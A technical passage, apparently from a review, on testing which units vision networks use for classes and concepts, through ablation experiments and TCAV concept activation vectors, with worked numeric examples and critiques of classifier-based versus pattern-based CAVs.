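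Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, did a similar experiment with emotional pictures. They called a channel in VGG-16 selective if it responded most strongly to the same kind of picture (pleasant, neutral or unpleasant) in two separate collections. They replaced the network's final layer with one that made a yes-or-no decision, such as unpleasant or not, and then silenced the channels selective for that emotion. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. In one collection, the largest drops were from 0.62 to 0.13 for unpleasant pictures and from 0.70 to 0.56 for pleasant ones. Silencing the same number of random channels had almost no effect.

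Amplifying the selective channels instead of silencing them raised the score for unpleasant pictures from 0.62 to 0.69. This is useful supporting evidence, because general damage to the network wouldn't explain an improvement. The drop to 0.13 after silencing is harder to interpret. Removing channels that count towards "unpleasant" lowers the classifier's output for that class on every picture, so it may label almost no pictures unpleasant even if the remaining channels still separate the two classes fairly well. Fitting a new decision threshold after silencing the channels would show how much of the drop comes from this shift.

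### Newer networks

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Components called attention heads pass information between patches, and small fully connected networks process each patch. Experimenters can therefore remove whole attention heads as well as individual units.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes a method for finding connected groups of units that represent a concept. In transformers, removing these groups lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points. The paper measures damage by the fall in the logit for convolutional networks and by the fall in accuracy for transformers. It uses accuracy for transformers because layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread, which can shrink a change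 in the logits even when the final decision changes.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (June 2026) addresses the original question more directly because it chose units by selectivity. It suppressed the 10% most face-selective units in the part of its model that processes images. The model then lost almost all of its ability to identify faces but kept most of its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the regions selective for those other categories did not have the same effect on face identification. Raising the activity of a selective region made the model more likely to report that region's category, whatever the image showed.

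Units in the body region respond to faces about as strongly as to bodies, but face identification apparently doesn't depend on them. However, selective units in this model form clusters on a two-dimensional sheet, which may make functions easier to separate than in an ordinary network.

Removal can also move accuracy from one class or group to another. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports that removing CLIP attention heads that carry information about gender raised accuracy by 7.6 points for doctors and 5.7 for soldiers, and lowered it by 5.4 for nurses. Average accuracy over the 19 classes with significant gender bias stayed about the same. The heads had made CLIP more likely to label photographs of female doctors "nurse". A class can therefore gain or lose accuracy because removal changes which other classes the network confuses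 it with.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports a difference between average and group accuracy. The researchers removed features, which are learned combinations of units, from one layer at a time. In the layer with the largest effect, this raised accuracy on the group of images the network classified least accurately from 22.4% to 36.6%, but raised overall accuracy only from 68.8% to 70.1%. Removing random features from that layer did not change the worst group's accuracy.

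Removing selective units can also improve recognition of other classes in audio models. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removed 26 units that were selective for both classical music and jazz. This caused more specific damage than removing random units, and recognition of country and pop improved.

### Fragile classes and fair comparisons

A large drop in recognition of one class may depend more on the class than on which units were removed. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed random halves of the layers in small networks. In a network for handwritten Japanese characters, removing half of the first layer's channels, chosen without regard to their responses to any class, lowered recognition of one class by 30.9 points and of another by only 0.4. Some classes may have fewer spare units, or be easier for the network to confuse with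 other classes.

If an experimenter had removed supposedly selective units and seen a drop of 30.9 points, the drop would have looked like strong evidence. Comparing it with the effect of removing random groups of units, as Barez and colleagues recommend, helps test this, provided that the random groups come from the same layer and the experimenter measures the drop in the same class. If removing random groups causes an average drop of 28 points in that class, the selective group's 30.9 is unremarkable.

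Even in a comparison with random units, the two groups differ in activity. Experimenters choose selective units that respond strongly to the class, so these units are usually more active than random ones on images of that class. Silencing them therefore changes the next layer's input more, regardless of what information they carry. Using random groups with similar average activations would account for this difference. Hayne and colleagues sorted groups of units by both activity and selectivity before removing them.

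### Zero or the mean

Setting a unit to zero removes the information it carries about the image, but can also give the next layer a value it has never received before. Suppose a unit has activation 5 on every image, and a unit in the next layer computes

ReLU(h − 4),

where h is the first unit's activation. The result is always 1. Setting h to zero changes the result to 0 and may damage every class, although the first unit carries no information about what the image shows. Replacing h with its mean, which is 5, changes nothing. Zeroing can therefore make units that are active on all images look too important, and such units have low class selectivity.

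When Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of channels from CIFAR-10 networks, replacing activations with their mean did more damage than zeroing them, though one might expect it to be gentler. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that many channels output zero on most images, so using the mean adds a weak false signal to every image. These signals could add up when hundreds of channels are replaced at once.

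The choice between zeroing a unit and setting it to its mean activation matters especially for units that count against a class. For example, a unit might be active on every image except those of dogs, and lower the dog logit when active. Zeroing it doesn't change accuracy on dog photographs, where its activation is already zero, but makes the network misclassify some other photographs as dogs. Setting it to its mean makes it active on dog photographs too, which lowers their dog logit.

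*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) takes such units into account when scoring the units of a vision transformer. For a given image, the score for a class is

|derivative of the class logit with respect to the unit × (activation − mean activation)|

This score estimates how far the logit would move if the unit took its mean value. For example, if the derivative is −0.2, the activation 0 and the mean 3, the score is |−0.2 × (0 − 3)|, or 0.6. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a unit that suppresses the class can score as highly as one that supports it. Like any estimate from a derivative, the score can be wrong when the change in activation is large.

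### Compensation by the remaining units

The remaining units can make up for ablated ones without further training, since some of them may already carry the same information. How many do depends partly on how the network was trained. Many networks are trained with dropout, which silences a random share of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others.

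Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding dropout to conv5, silencing half of its channels at each training step. This network was two points less accurate overall before any channel was removed, but removing any single conv5 channel did much less damage to the class it affected most. Single channels in conv4, the layer before, became more important to particular classes. Their standard AlexNet already used dropout in fc6 and fc7, so single-unit ablations in those layers probably underestimate how much the network uses the information a unit carries.

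Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found that one group of selective units can compensate for the loss of another. They used 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to study a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise people. Some units responded selectively to one person and others to several. Removing all the single-person units did about as much harm as removing a random 10% of all units, and recognition remained good. Removing all the units selective for several people did even less harm.

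However, the recognition scores come from a separate classifier fitted to each layer's activations, in effect a probe. The result is good evidence that the two groups carry overlapping information, but the network's own output layer has fixed weights, so its accuracy could have fallen more than the probe's did.

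## What does a TCAV score measure, and can it be traced to units?

A TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small change in one layer's activations, in the direction of a chosen concept, would raise the class logit. TCAV removes nothing from the network, so there is no need to choose between replacing a unit's activation with zero or with its mean, and the remaining units have nothing to compensate for. But TCAV therefore doesn't test what the network does without a unit.

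### From striped pictures to a score

Kim and colleagues explain the method with stripes and zebras. The user first collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. "Striped" need not be one of the network's classes, and a small set can be enough. They used 30 pictures from a search engine for each concept and found that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried did.

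The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer. In AlexNet's conv5, each picture gives 43,264 activations, one per unit. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The classifier multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds the results, and classifies a picture as striped if the sum exceeds a threshold. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is the list of weights rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points to the striped side.

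The zebra photographs come in only now. For each one, the user calculates the gradient g of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations a. The conceptual sensitivity S is the slope of the logit in the direction of the CAV:

S = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [logit(a + εv) − logit(a)] ÷ ε = g · v

The dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The score for the whole class is

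TCAV score = zebra photographs with S above 0 ÷ all zebra photographs

If S is positive for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9. A score near 0 means that a step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for almost none of the photographs.

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction for testing multiple hypotheses. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test eliminated CAVs that had given "dotted" a high score for zebras. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that the released TCAV code compares the concept's scores with scores from CAVs trained on random pictures, instead of with 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept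 Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), a review, describes the test in this second form.

A TCAV score can pass the test against 0.5 without being high, because passing only shows that the score is consistent. For example, if 500 scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean is more than three standard errors above 0.5, so it passes.

The choice of comparison pictures affects a CAV, as it does a localizer. A direction that separates striped pictures from random photographs may partly represent "texture". Kim and colleagues also describe a relative CAV, for which the classifier separates striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. This removes some of what the three textures share.

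The classifier in the first half of TCAV is a linear probe. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the probe's accuracy only to judge whether the layer encodes the concept, and uses the sensitivity to judge whether the network uses it.

### A test with captions

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose strategy they could find out without it. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each one, and trained four networks with different amounts of caption noise. At a noise level of 0, the caption always named the class, while at 0.3 it had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word, such as "rabbit". A network could learn to classify by the object, the caption, or both.

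To see whether the network had learned to use the image or the caption, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions, which should be low if it relied on the captions. They then calculated TCAV scores for an image concept, defined by the pictures of each class, and a caption concept, defined by pictures in which every pixel outside the caption was shuffled.

For cabs, the networks used the image more than the caption at all noise levels, and both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were high. For cucumbers, both measures rose with the noise level. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps for networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. These maps highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The participants correctly identified which concept mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

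This is reasonable evidence that TCAV can identify which of two very different concepts a network relies on. The comparison with saliency maps is uneven, because people had to interpret the maps, while the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies directly. The ground truth comes from removing captions from the pictures, not units from the network, so the experiment doesn't show which units carried the caption information or whether TCAV could have found them.

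### Each unit's share of the sensitivity

The formula for S does contain a number for every unit. Written out, it is

S = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + vₙgₙ

so unit j has the share vⱼ × gⱼ. Here vⱼ is the unit's entry in the CAV, and gⱼ is the derivative of the class logit with respect to the unit. Kim and colleagues present S as a quantity for a whole concept and don't break it down, so reading it unit by unit is a derived use of TCAV. For one zebra photograph and a layer of three units, the shares might be:

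| Unit | Entry in the "striped" CAV | Derivative of the zebra logit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.12 |
| C | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The sensitivity is 0.28, and most of it comes from unit A. Unit B also has a large entry in the CAV, but raising its activation lowers the zebra logit. Unit C, which may respond to manes, affects the logit far more than the others but contributes nothing to the sensitivity, because its entry in the "striped" CAV is zero. Someone looking for the units that matter for the zebra class in general could use zebra photographs as the concept pictures, making "zebra" both the concept and the class.

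One could rank units for a class by averaging each unit's share over the class's images. Because the CAV is the same for every image, the average share is vⱼ times the average derivative. A channel's share is the sum of its shares at all positions. Averaging the CAV over positions first can give a different result. Suppose a channel has two positions, with CAV entries of 0.5 and −0.5 and derivatives of 2 and −2. Its share at each position is 1, for a total of 2, but averaging the CAV first would give 0 because the two entries cancel.

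A share describes a small step in which every unit moves in proportion to its CAV entry, so it also doesn't estimate the damage from ablation. Setting unit j to zero removes its whole activation aⱼ, and the gradient's estimate of the resulting drop in the logit is gⱼ × aⱼ. If the derivative gⱼ is 0.3, the activation aⱼ is 20 and the CAV entry is 0.01, the share is 0.003, but the estimated drop from zeroing the unit is 6. Accuracy also depends on the other classes' logits, which a share for zebras doesn't include.

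Several published methods come close to this use of TCAV. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) calculate the same products vⱼ × gⱼ for the last convolutional layer. They enlarge the result to the size of the image to show where the network is sensitive to the concept, but they don't use it to rank channels.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) averages the CAV over positions to get one number per channel and sets negative values to zero. It combines these numbers with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from all-zero activations to the actual ones. The units' contributions under this method add up to the difference in the logit between the two ends of the path, so they are closer to the effect of zeroing than a single gradient is. Finally, *Visual-TCAV* sums the results over only the regions where the concept appears,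 which gives one number per concept. In one picture of an ox that the network had misclassified as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

*HINT* (2022) describes a third approach, training classifiers to separate the image regions of different concepts. The classifiers' weights represent each unit's contribution to that classification. Another score is based on Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many combinations of other units.

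No published experiment appears to rank units by vⱼ × gⱼ, remove the highest-ranked ones and measure accuracy class by class. It is therefore unclear how well the shares predict the loss of accuracy from ablation, although the experiment would take little compute to run on AlexNet.

### What the published score discards

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, not its size. In AlexNet's fc7, the zebra logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, so the gradient is the list of output weights. The gradient, and therefore S, is the same for every photograph, so any CAV gets a score of exactly 0 or 1. Concepts with sensitivities of 0.001 and 5 both score 1. De Santis and colleagues similarly note that "grass" and "dimples" might have identical scores for golf balls even if one contributes far more to the prediction. Schrouff and colleagues found that even a concept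 the network doesn't use can get a significant score.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. A photograph with sensitivity S contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply. With α = 1, a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as 0.504 and a sensitivity of 2 counts as 0.977. A concept that has no effect on the logit for any photograph then scores 0.5, whereas the original formula gives it 0, the same as a concept that always lowers the logit.

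Even the exact size of S gives only a slope. Schrouff and colleagues note that a steep slope could accompany a rise in the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposes taking a step along the CAV and measuring the change in output, which accounts for ReLUs that switch on or off along the way.

The score S is the sum of the units' shares, so it doesn't show how large each share is. S is 0.3 if one unit has a share of 0.3 and the rest have none. It is also 0.3 if one unit has a share of 5, another has −4.7 and the rest have none, even though those two units have strong, opposite effects.

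The score also leaves out units outside the layer where it is calculated. The gradient at conv5 reflects what later layers do with conv5's activations, but S does not show which conv3 or conv4 channels produced them. Removing a conv3 channel might abolish conv5's response to stripes, even though that channel has no share in the sensitivity calculated at conv5.

Kim and colleagues repeated TCAV in every layer of GoogLeNet. Stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while a concept for people's race had a stronger influence on "ping-pong ball" closer to the output. But each layer's CAV is trained separately. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that CAVs can be inconsistent across layers, meaning that no two from different layers have the same effect when added to the activations. *GCAV* (2025) addresses this by deriving every layer's CAV from one shared representation of the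 concept. This makes the layers easier to compare, but each score still comes from a single layer.

### Large weights on noise units

Reading vⱼ × gⱼ as a unit's part in the network's use of stripes assumes that vⱼ measures how strongly the unit encodes stripes. This assumption can fail badly if v comes from a classifier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), warning that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed.

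A classifier learns a filter, which is a set of weights for reading a signal out of many measurements. A filter differs from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal is present in each measurement.

A layer with two units is enough to show the difference. Let unit B have an activation of 5 on bright pictures and 1 on dim ones, whatever they show. Let unit A do the same, but with an extra 1 if the picture contains stripes:

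| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Striped, dim | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain, bright | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Plain, dim | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit B's activation is unrelated to stripes, with a mean of 3 on both striped and plain pictures. Unit A can't separate the two sets alone, since a plain bright picture activates it more than a striped dim one. Subtracting B's activation from A's removes the effect of brightness and separates the sets perfectly. The classifier therefore learns a weight of 1 for A and −1 for B, and the CAV is (0.71, −0.71). Judging the units by the size of their weights would wrongly suggest that B encodes stripes as strongly as A.

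The noise unit can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and a second has 0.04, but the noise in the two is related. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

Conversely, a strongly active unit that carries the concept can have a small entry in the CAV, because the weights depend on the scale of the activations. If a unit's activations were ten times as large, a linear classifier such as unpenalised logistic regression would give it a tenth of the weight to keep the weighted sum the same.

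### Pattern-based CAVs

Pahde and colleagues reverse the direction of the prediction. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activations, they predict each unit's activation from the label. The best-fitting slope for unit j is the covariance of its activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. With only two labels, 0 and 1, this simplifies to

vⱼ = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

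In the example, the entry is 4 − 3 = 1 for unit A and 3 − 3 = 0 for unit B. If a unit's activations grow tenfold, so does its entry. Noise unrelated to the concept doesn't change the expected result. Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already recommended the difference of means because it made TCAV scores more consistent. De Santis and colleagues also use it, as does *ConEx* (2026), a method for making concept-based heat maps.

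Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on image collections in which they controlled where the concept appeared. For example, they stamped a time onto 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin images, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. This let them compare each picture with a copy that lacked the concept and treat the change in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction, while classifier-based CAVs were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

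The test of direction favours the pattern-based CAV by design, since the average of those paired changes is itself a difference of means. An experiment with artificial birds is more independent. One body part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each of ten classes, and all other parts varied at random, so the networks had to use the defining part. Its TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the average distance from 0.5 was 0.5, the maximum, in all three networks tested. CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier reached the maximum in ResNet18 but fell short in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. (The measure ignores direction, so a score of 0 would count as perfect too.)

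Pahde and colleagues made two observations about single units. For the wings in VGG16, negative shares from noise in the classifier-based CAV outweighed the positive ones and gave S the wrong sign. For the time stamp, the channels with the largest entries in the pattern-based CAV responded to the stamp, while some of those in the classifier-based CAV responded to other things. This is encouraging for tracing concepts to units, but they inspected only a few channels and did not remove them.

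A difference of means reflects everything that distinguishes the two sets of pictures. If most of the striped pictures show animals and the random ones don't, units that respond to fur will also have positive entries. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future research.

If the concept is a class, such as zebras against all other images, the entry vⱼ in a pattern-based CAV is also the numerator of Morcos and colleagues' formula for class selectivity. Ranking units by these entries therefore ranks them by selectivity without the division by overall activity. Only the gradient adds information about how the network uses each unit.

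In that case, without rescaling v, the product vⱼ × gⱼ estimates how much the zebra logit would fall if unit j's activation dropped from its mean on zebras to its mean on other images. Replacing a unit's activation with its mean is a similar change, so there is some reason to expect these shares to predict ablation damage better than selectivity does.

They can still miss a unit that the network needs. Return to units A and B, and suppose that the zebra logit depends on them in one of three ways:

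| Zebra logit | Shares of A and B, classifier-based CAV | Shares of A and B, pattern-based CAV | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 and 0 | 1 and 0 | None |
| A + B | 0.71 and −0.71 | 1 and 0 | Brightness affects the logit less |
| A − B | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 0 | Brightness outweighs stripes |

Adding stripes to a picture raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, so it raises the logit by 1 in all three networks. The pattern-based CAV correctly gives S = 1 each time. The classifier-based CAV gives 0.71, 0 and 1.41, so stripes would appear to have no effect in the second network.

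But the third network uses B to cancel the effect of brightness. Without B, the logit is just A, which is 5 for a plain bright picture and 2 for a striped dim one, so the network can no longer recognise stripes. The pattern-based CAV gives B no share, while the classifier-based CAV gives B the same share as A. Pattern-based CAVs are therefore better for estimating what a concept does to a logit, but ranking units by them will miss those that help only by cancelling noise. Ablating A and B together, and then each alone, would reveal B's role.

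## Do concept activation vectors point to what the network uses?

A CAV points partly to what the network uses and partly to other information in the layer. The linear classifier behind it learns from anything that separates the concept pictures from the others, whether or not the later layers depend on it. The closest test of how much this matters compared linear probes with ablation on the same groups of units.

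### Groups that reveal a class and groups that matter

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They used 50 classes for AlexNet, including juncos (a kind of bird) and bookcases, and eight classes for the other networks. For one class and one layer at a time, they calculated each unit's selectivity (its mean activation on that class minus its mean activation on other classes) and its magnitude (its mean activation overall).

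They sorted the layer's units into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each of those into four equal groups by magnitude, which gave 16 groups. For each of the 16, they trained a probe to recognise the class from those units alone. They then set the same units to zero in the network and measured the damage.

Hayne and colleagues measured damage by the rank deficit, the number of places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of all classes. If the network ranks "junco" first for a photograph before the removal and 41st after it, the deficit is 40. They averaged this over the photographs of the class, which can hide a lot of variation. Among 50 photographs, a mean deficit of 50 could mean that the class fell 50 places for every photograph, or that it fell 500 places for five of them and didn't move for the rest.

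In AlexNet and VGG16, the results looked roughly like this:

| Group of units | Accuracy of the probe | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Most selective for the class, most active | High | By far the largest |
| Most selective for the class, less active | High | Mostly small |
| Most selective against the class | High | Little or none |
| Weakly selective | Lower | Mostly small |

Removing the most selective and most active group of units in AlexNet's conv3 lowered the rank of bookcases by nearly 300 places. Juncos never fell more than 60 places, and the group whose removal hurt them most was in fc7. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing the most selective and most active group also did the most damage, but other groups mattered more than they did in AlexNet, especially highly active ones in MobileNetV2. Hayne and colleagues conclude that the units identified by probes are only weakly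 related to those identified by ablation. They think linear decoding is still somewhat useful because the two sets overlap.

The other 15 groups in the grid serve as a control, since they have the same number of units and come from the same layer. But some of the mismatch comes from how damage was measured. A probe can treat low activation in units selective against bookcases as evidence for a bookcase, and the network may do the same. The rank deficit, however, is measured only on photographs of the class itself, where zeroing these units changes little, so replacing their activations with the mean would be a fairer test. The small damage from zeroing the selective but less active groups is better evidence that a probe can decode information the network doesn't need, although zeroing a weakly active unit also changes less than zeroing a strongly active one.

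The experiment is relevant to the CAV but only indirectly to the TCAV score, because the probes lacked the gradient step, which might have eliminated units that the later layers ignore. Hayne and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each group, whereas a CAV covers the whole layer and may give a group little weight if other units carry the same information.

The connection is closer for pattern-based CAVs, because they rank units by this same selectivity when the concept is the class itself. The whole top strip, a quarter of the layer, would rank first, although in AlexNet most of the damage came from the most active quarter of that strip.

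### Similar predictions from different units

Two linear models can also make similar predictions while giving their largest weights to units with very different functions. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle fitted two models to the same activations from AlexNet's fc6 to predict how strongly one person's fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, reacted to photographs. One was a ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and tends to spread them over many units. The other was a lasso regression, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and sets many of them to zero, and it was restricted to positive weights. The two models predicted the region's responses to 1,000 new photographs about equally well.

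Prince and colleagues then removed the 1% of fc6 units with the largest weights in each model, about 41 of 4,096, and measured the loss of accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correlation between the two sets of losses was only 0.149, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Several of the classes that the lasso lesion harmed most, such as trombones and balance beams, have photographs with faces in them. The ridge lesion most harmed classes such as container ships and poles.

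These models predicted brain responses in one person, so the 0.149 figure doesn't apply to CAVs. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the ridge model, because its top 1% of units may hold only a small part of its total weight. Still, the usual classifier for CAVs has the same kind of penalty on squared weights, so high accuracy doesn't show that a CAV's largest entries belong to the units that matter. A user can check by calculating the CAV in two ways, for example with a classifier and with a difference of means, and removing the top units of each. If the two removals harm different classes, the user can't tell from the CAVs' accuracy which set of units the network needs for the concept.

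### Scores that change from run to run

The TCAV score includes the gradient, but it isn't always stable, because a CAV depends on which random pictures the user draws. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of a concept that could score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, so the conclusion can change even though the network and the concept pictures are the same.

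They kept the concept examples fixed and proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments with 10 to 300 random examples agreed with this for images, text and tables, and for both classifier-based and pattern-based CAVs. A photograph's sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

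The variance of the TCAV score often doesn't. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments it soon levelled off or hardly fell at all. The reason is that the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which a photograph's sensitivity varies around an underlying value μ with a standard deviation of σ/√N. The chance that the photograph counts as positive is then Φ(√N × μ/σ), which gives:

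| Underlying sensitivity μ | 100 pictures | 2,500 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 84% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01σ | 54% | 69% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding more pictures resolves the first case quickly and the second very slowly. It never resolves the third, because the sensitivity is still equally likely to be positive or negative, however small it becomes.

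TCAV uses the same CAV for every photograph of a class, so when the CAV changes between runs, the directional derivatives of many photographs can change sign together. In AlexNet's fc7, the gradient of the zebra logit is the same for every photograph, so they can only change sign together. At that layer, a concept with no underlying effect would score 0 in about half the runs and 1 in the other half, even with a million random pictures in each run.

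Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues did. Averaging s independent runs divides the variance of the score by s. In the fc7 example, averaging 20 runs would reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.11.

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with this advice because splitting a fixed set of pictures makes every CAV noisier. Suppose the underlying sensitivity is 0.1σ and the user has 500 pictures. A single CAV trained on all of them gives a positive sensitivity 98.7% of the time. If the user instead trains five CAVs on 100 pictures each, each CAV gives a positive sensitivity only 84% of the time, so the average score moves towards 0.5 even though the concept has a real effect.

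One proposal is to train a single CAV on all the pictures and use a smooth score, α-TCAV, with the steepness set separately for each photograph. Each photograph contributes Φ(S/τ) to the score, where S is its sensitivity and τ is the estimated standard deviation of S due to the choice of pictures. If S is 0.02 and τ is 0.04, the photograph contributes Φ(0.5), or 0.69, whereas the ordinary score would count it as 1. Under the model's assumptions, 0.69 is the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive. A flatter version of the score has the same expected value as the average over several runs and roughly a third less variance.

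Dividing by τ only partly solves the problem. If a concept has no effect, S/τ has a standard deviation of 1 however many pictures are used, so the photograph's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, which is lower than the 1/4 of the yes-or-no count but doesn't shrink with more pictures. With a fixed steepness α, the contribution Φ(αS) does approach 0.5 as S shrinks, but it is no longer a probability. For someone who uses the ordinary score, several runs are still safer when a concept might be close to neutral.

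This instability matters less for ranking units, because a unit's share of the sensitivity doesn't depend on counting signs. When the direction itself matters, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend pattern-based CAVs with as many random pictures as possible. But their result leaves out the noise from the concept pictures, which are usually few. If a unit's activations have a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, then with 30 concept pictures and 300 random ones, the standard error of the unit's entry in the CAV is √(1/30 + 1/300), or 0.19. With 3,000 random pictures it is still 0.18, so reducing it much further requires more concept pictures.

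### Layers that disagree

A score can be stable in every layer and still differ between layers. *Explaining Explainability* shows that CAVs in two layers have exactly the same effect for every picture only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats at intervals of one step along the earlier layer's CAV. A network with ReLUs is very unlikely to meet this condition. The researchers also used gradient descent to search for the best matching direction in the later layer of a ResNet-50, but some mismatch always remained. Ordinary CAVs for "striped" did match each other better than CAVs from random pictures did.

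They found contradictory TCAV scores in a network trained on Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain several small objects whose colour, shape and texture the researchers control. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Poor decoding can't explain this, since the CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. In the ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on tigers and leopards in the penultimate layer tested, but the scores in earlier layers suggested no influence.

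To find out how often this happens, they calculated

consistency = |2 × (share of layers where the score is above its random baseline − 0.5)|

The baseline is the mean score of CAVs trained on random pictures. Consistency is 1 if the influence has the same direction in all layers, 0 if the layers are evenly split between the two directions, and 0.5 if a quarter of the layers have the opposite direction from the rest.

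| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% of cases | 14% of cases |
| Evenly split | 5.5% of cases | 2.1% of cases |

Most scores thus agree in direction, but testing only one layer carries considerable risk. The researchers recommend calculating CAVs in several layers. They suspect that CAVs in different layers represent different components of the same concept, in which case scores that disagree may both be correct. Someone looking for units should then remove the top units of each layer separately.

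### Concepts that overlap

Even a precise CAV may represent more than its label. In the bird photographs that Schnoor and colleagues studied, attributes such as plumage colour are more common in some species than in others, so a CAV for an attribute can partly represent the species. They calculated a second direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. The share of photographs with a positive sensitivity sometimes differed considerably between the two directions.

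More data did not correct this. For some of the smooth scores, the error relative to the within-species direction rose slightly as pictures were added, because the extra pictures gave a more precise estimate of a direction that still included the species. Comparing pictures within species can correct the problem when the collection has suitable labels.

*Explaining Explainability* tests overlap, which it calls entanglement, in three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape are independent. In the second, only triangles are red. In the third, all triangles are red and nothing else is. The paper measures the similarity of two CAVs by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The "red" and "triangle" CAVs showed no positive similarity in the network trained on the first version and a small one in the network trained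 on the second. In the network trained on the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

The association changed the TCAV scores too. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, and in the first network only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second network "red" also had a high score. This network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers think it is unlikely to use red and call the score misleading.

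That conclusion may be too strong. If the network recognises striped triangles of every colour, red isn't necessary. But every red object in the second collection is a triangle, so red could still raise the logit, and a TCAV score measures only whether the logit would rise. Showing the network striped squares in red and in blue would test this. If the red ones get a higher logit for "striped triangles", the network does respond to red, as the score indicates.

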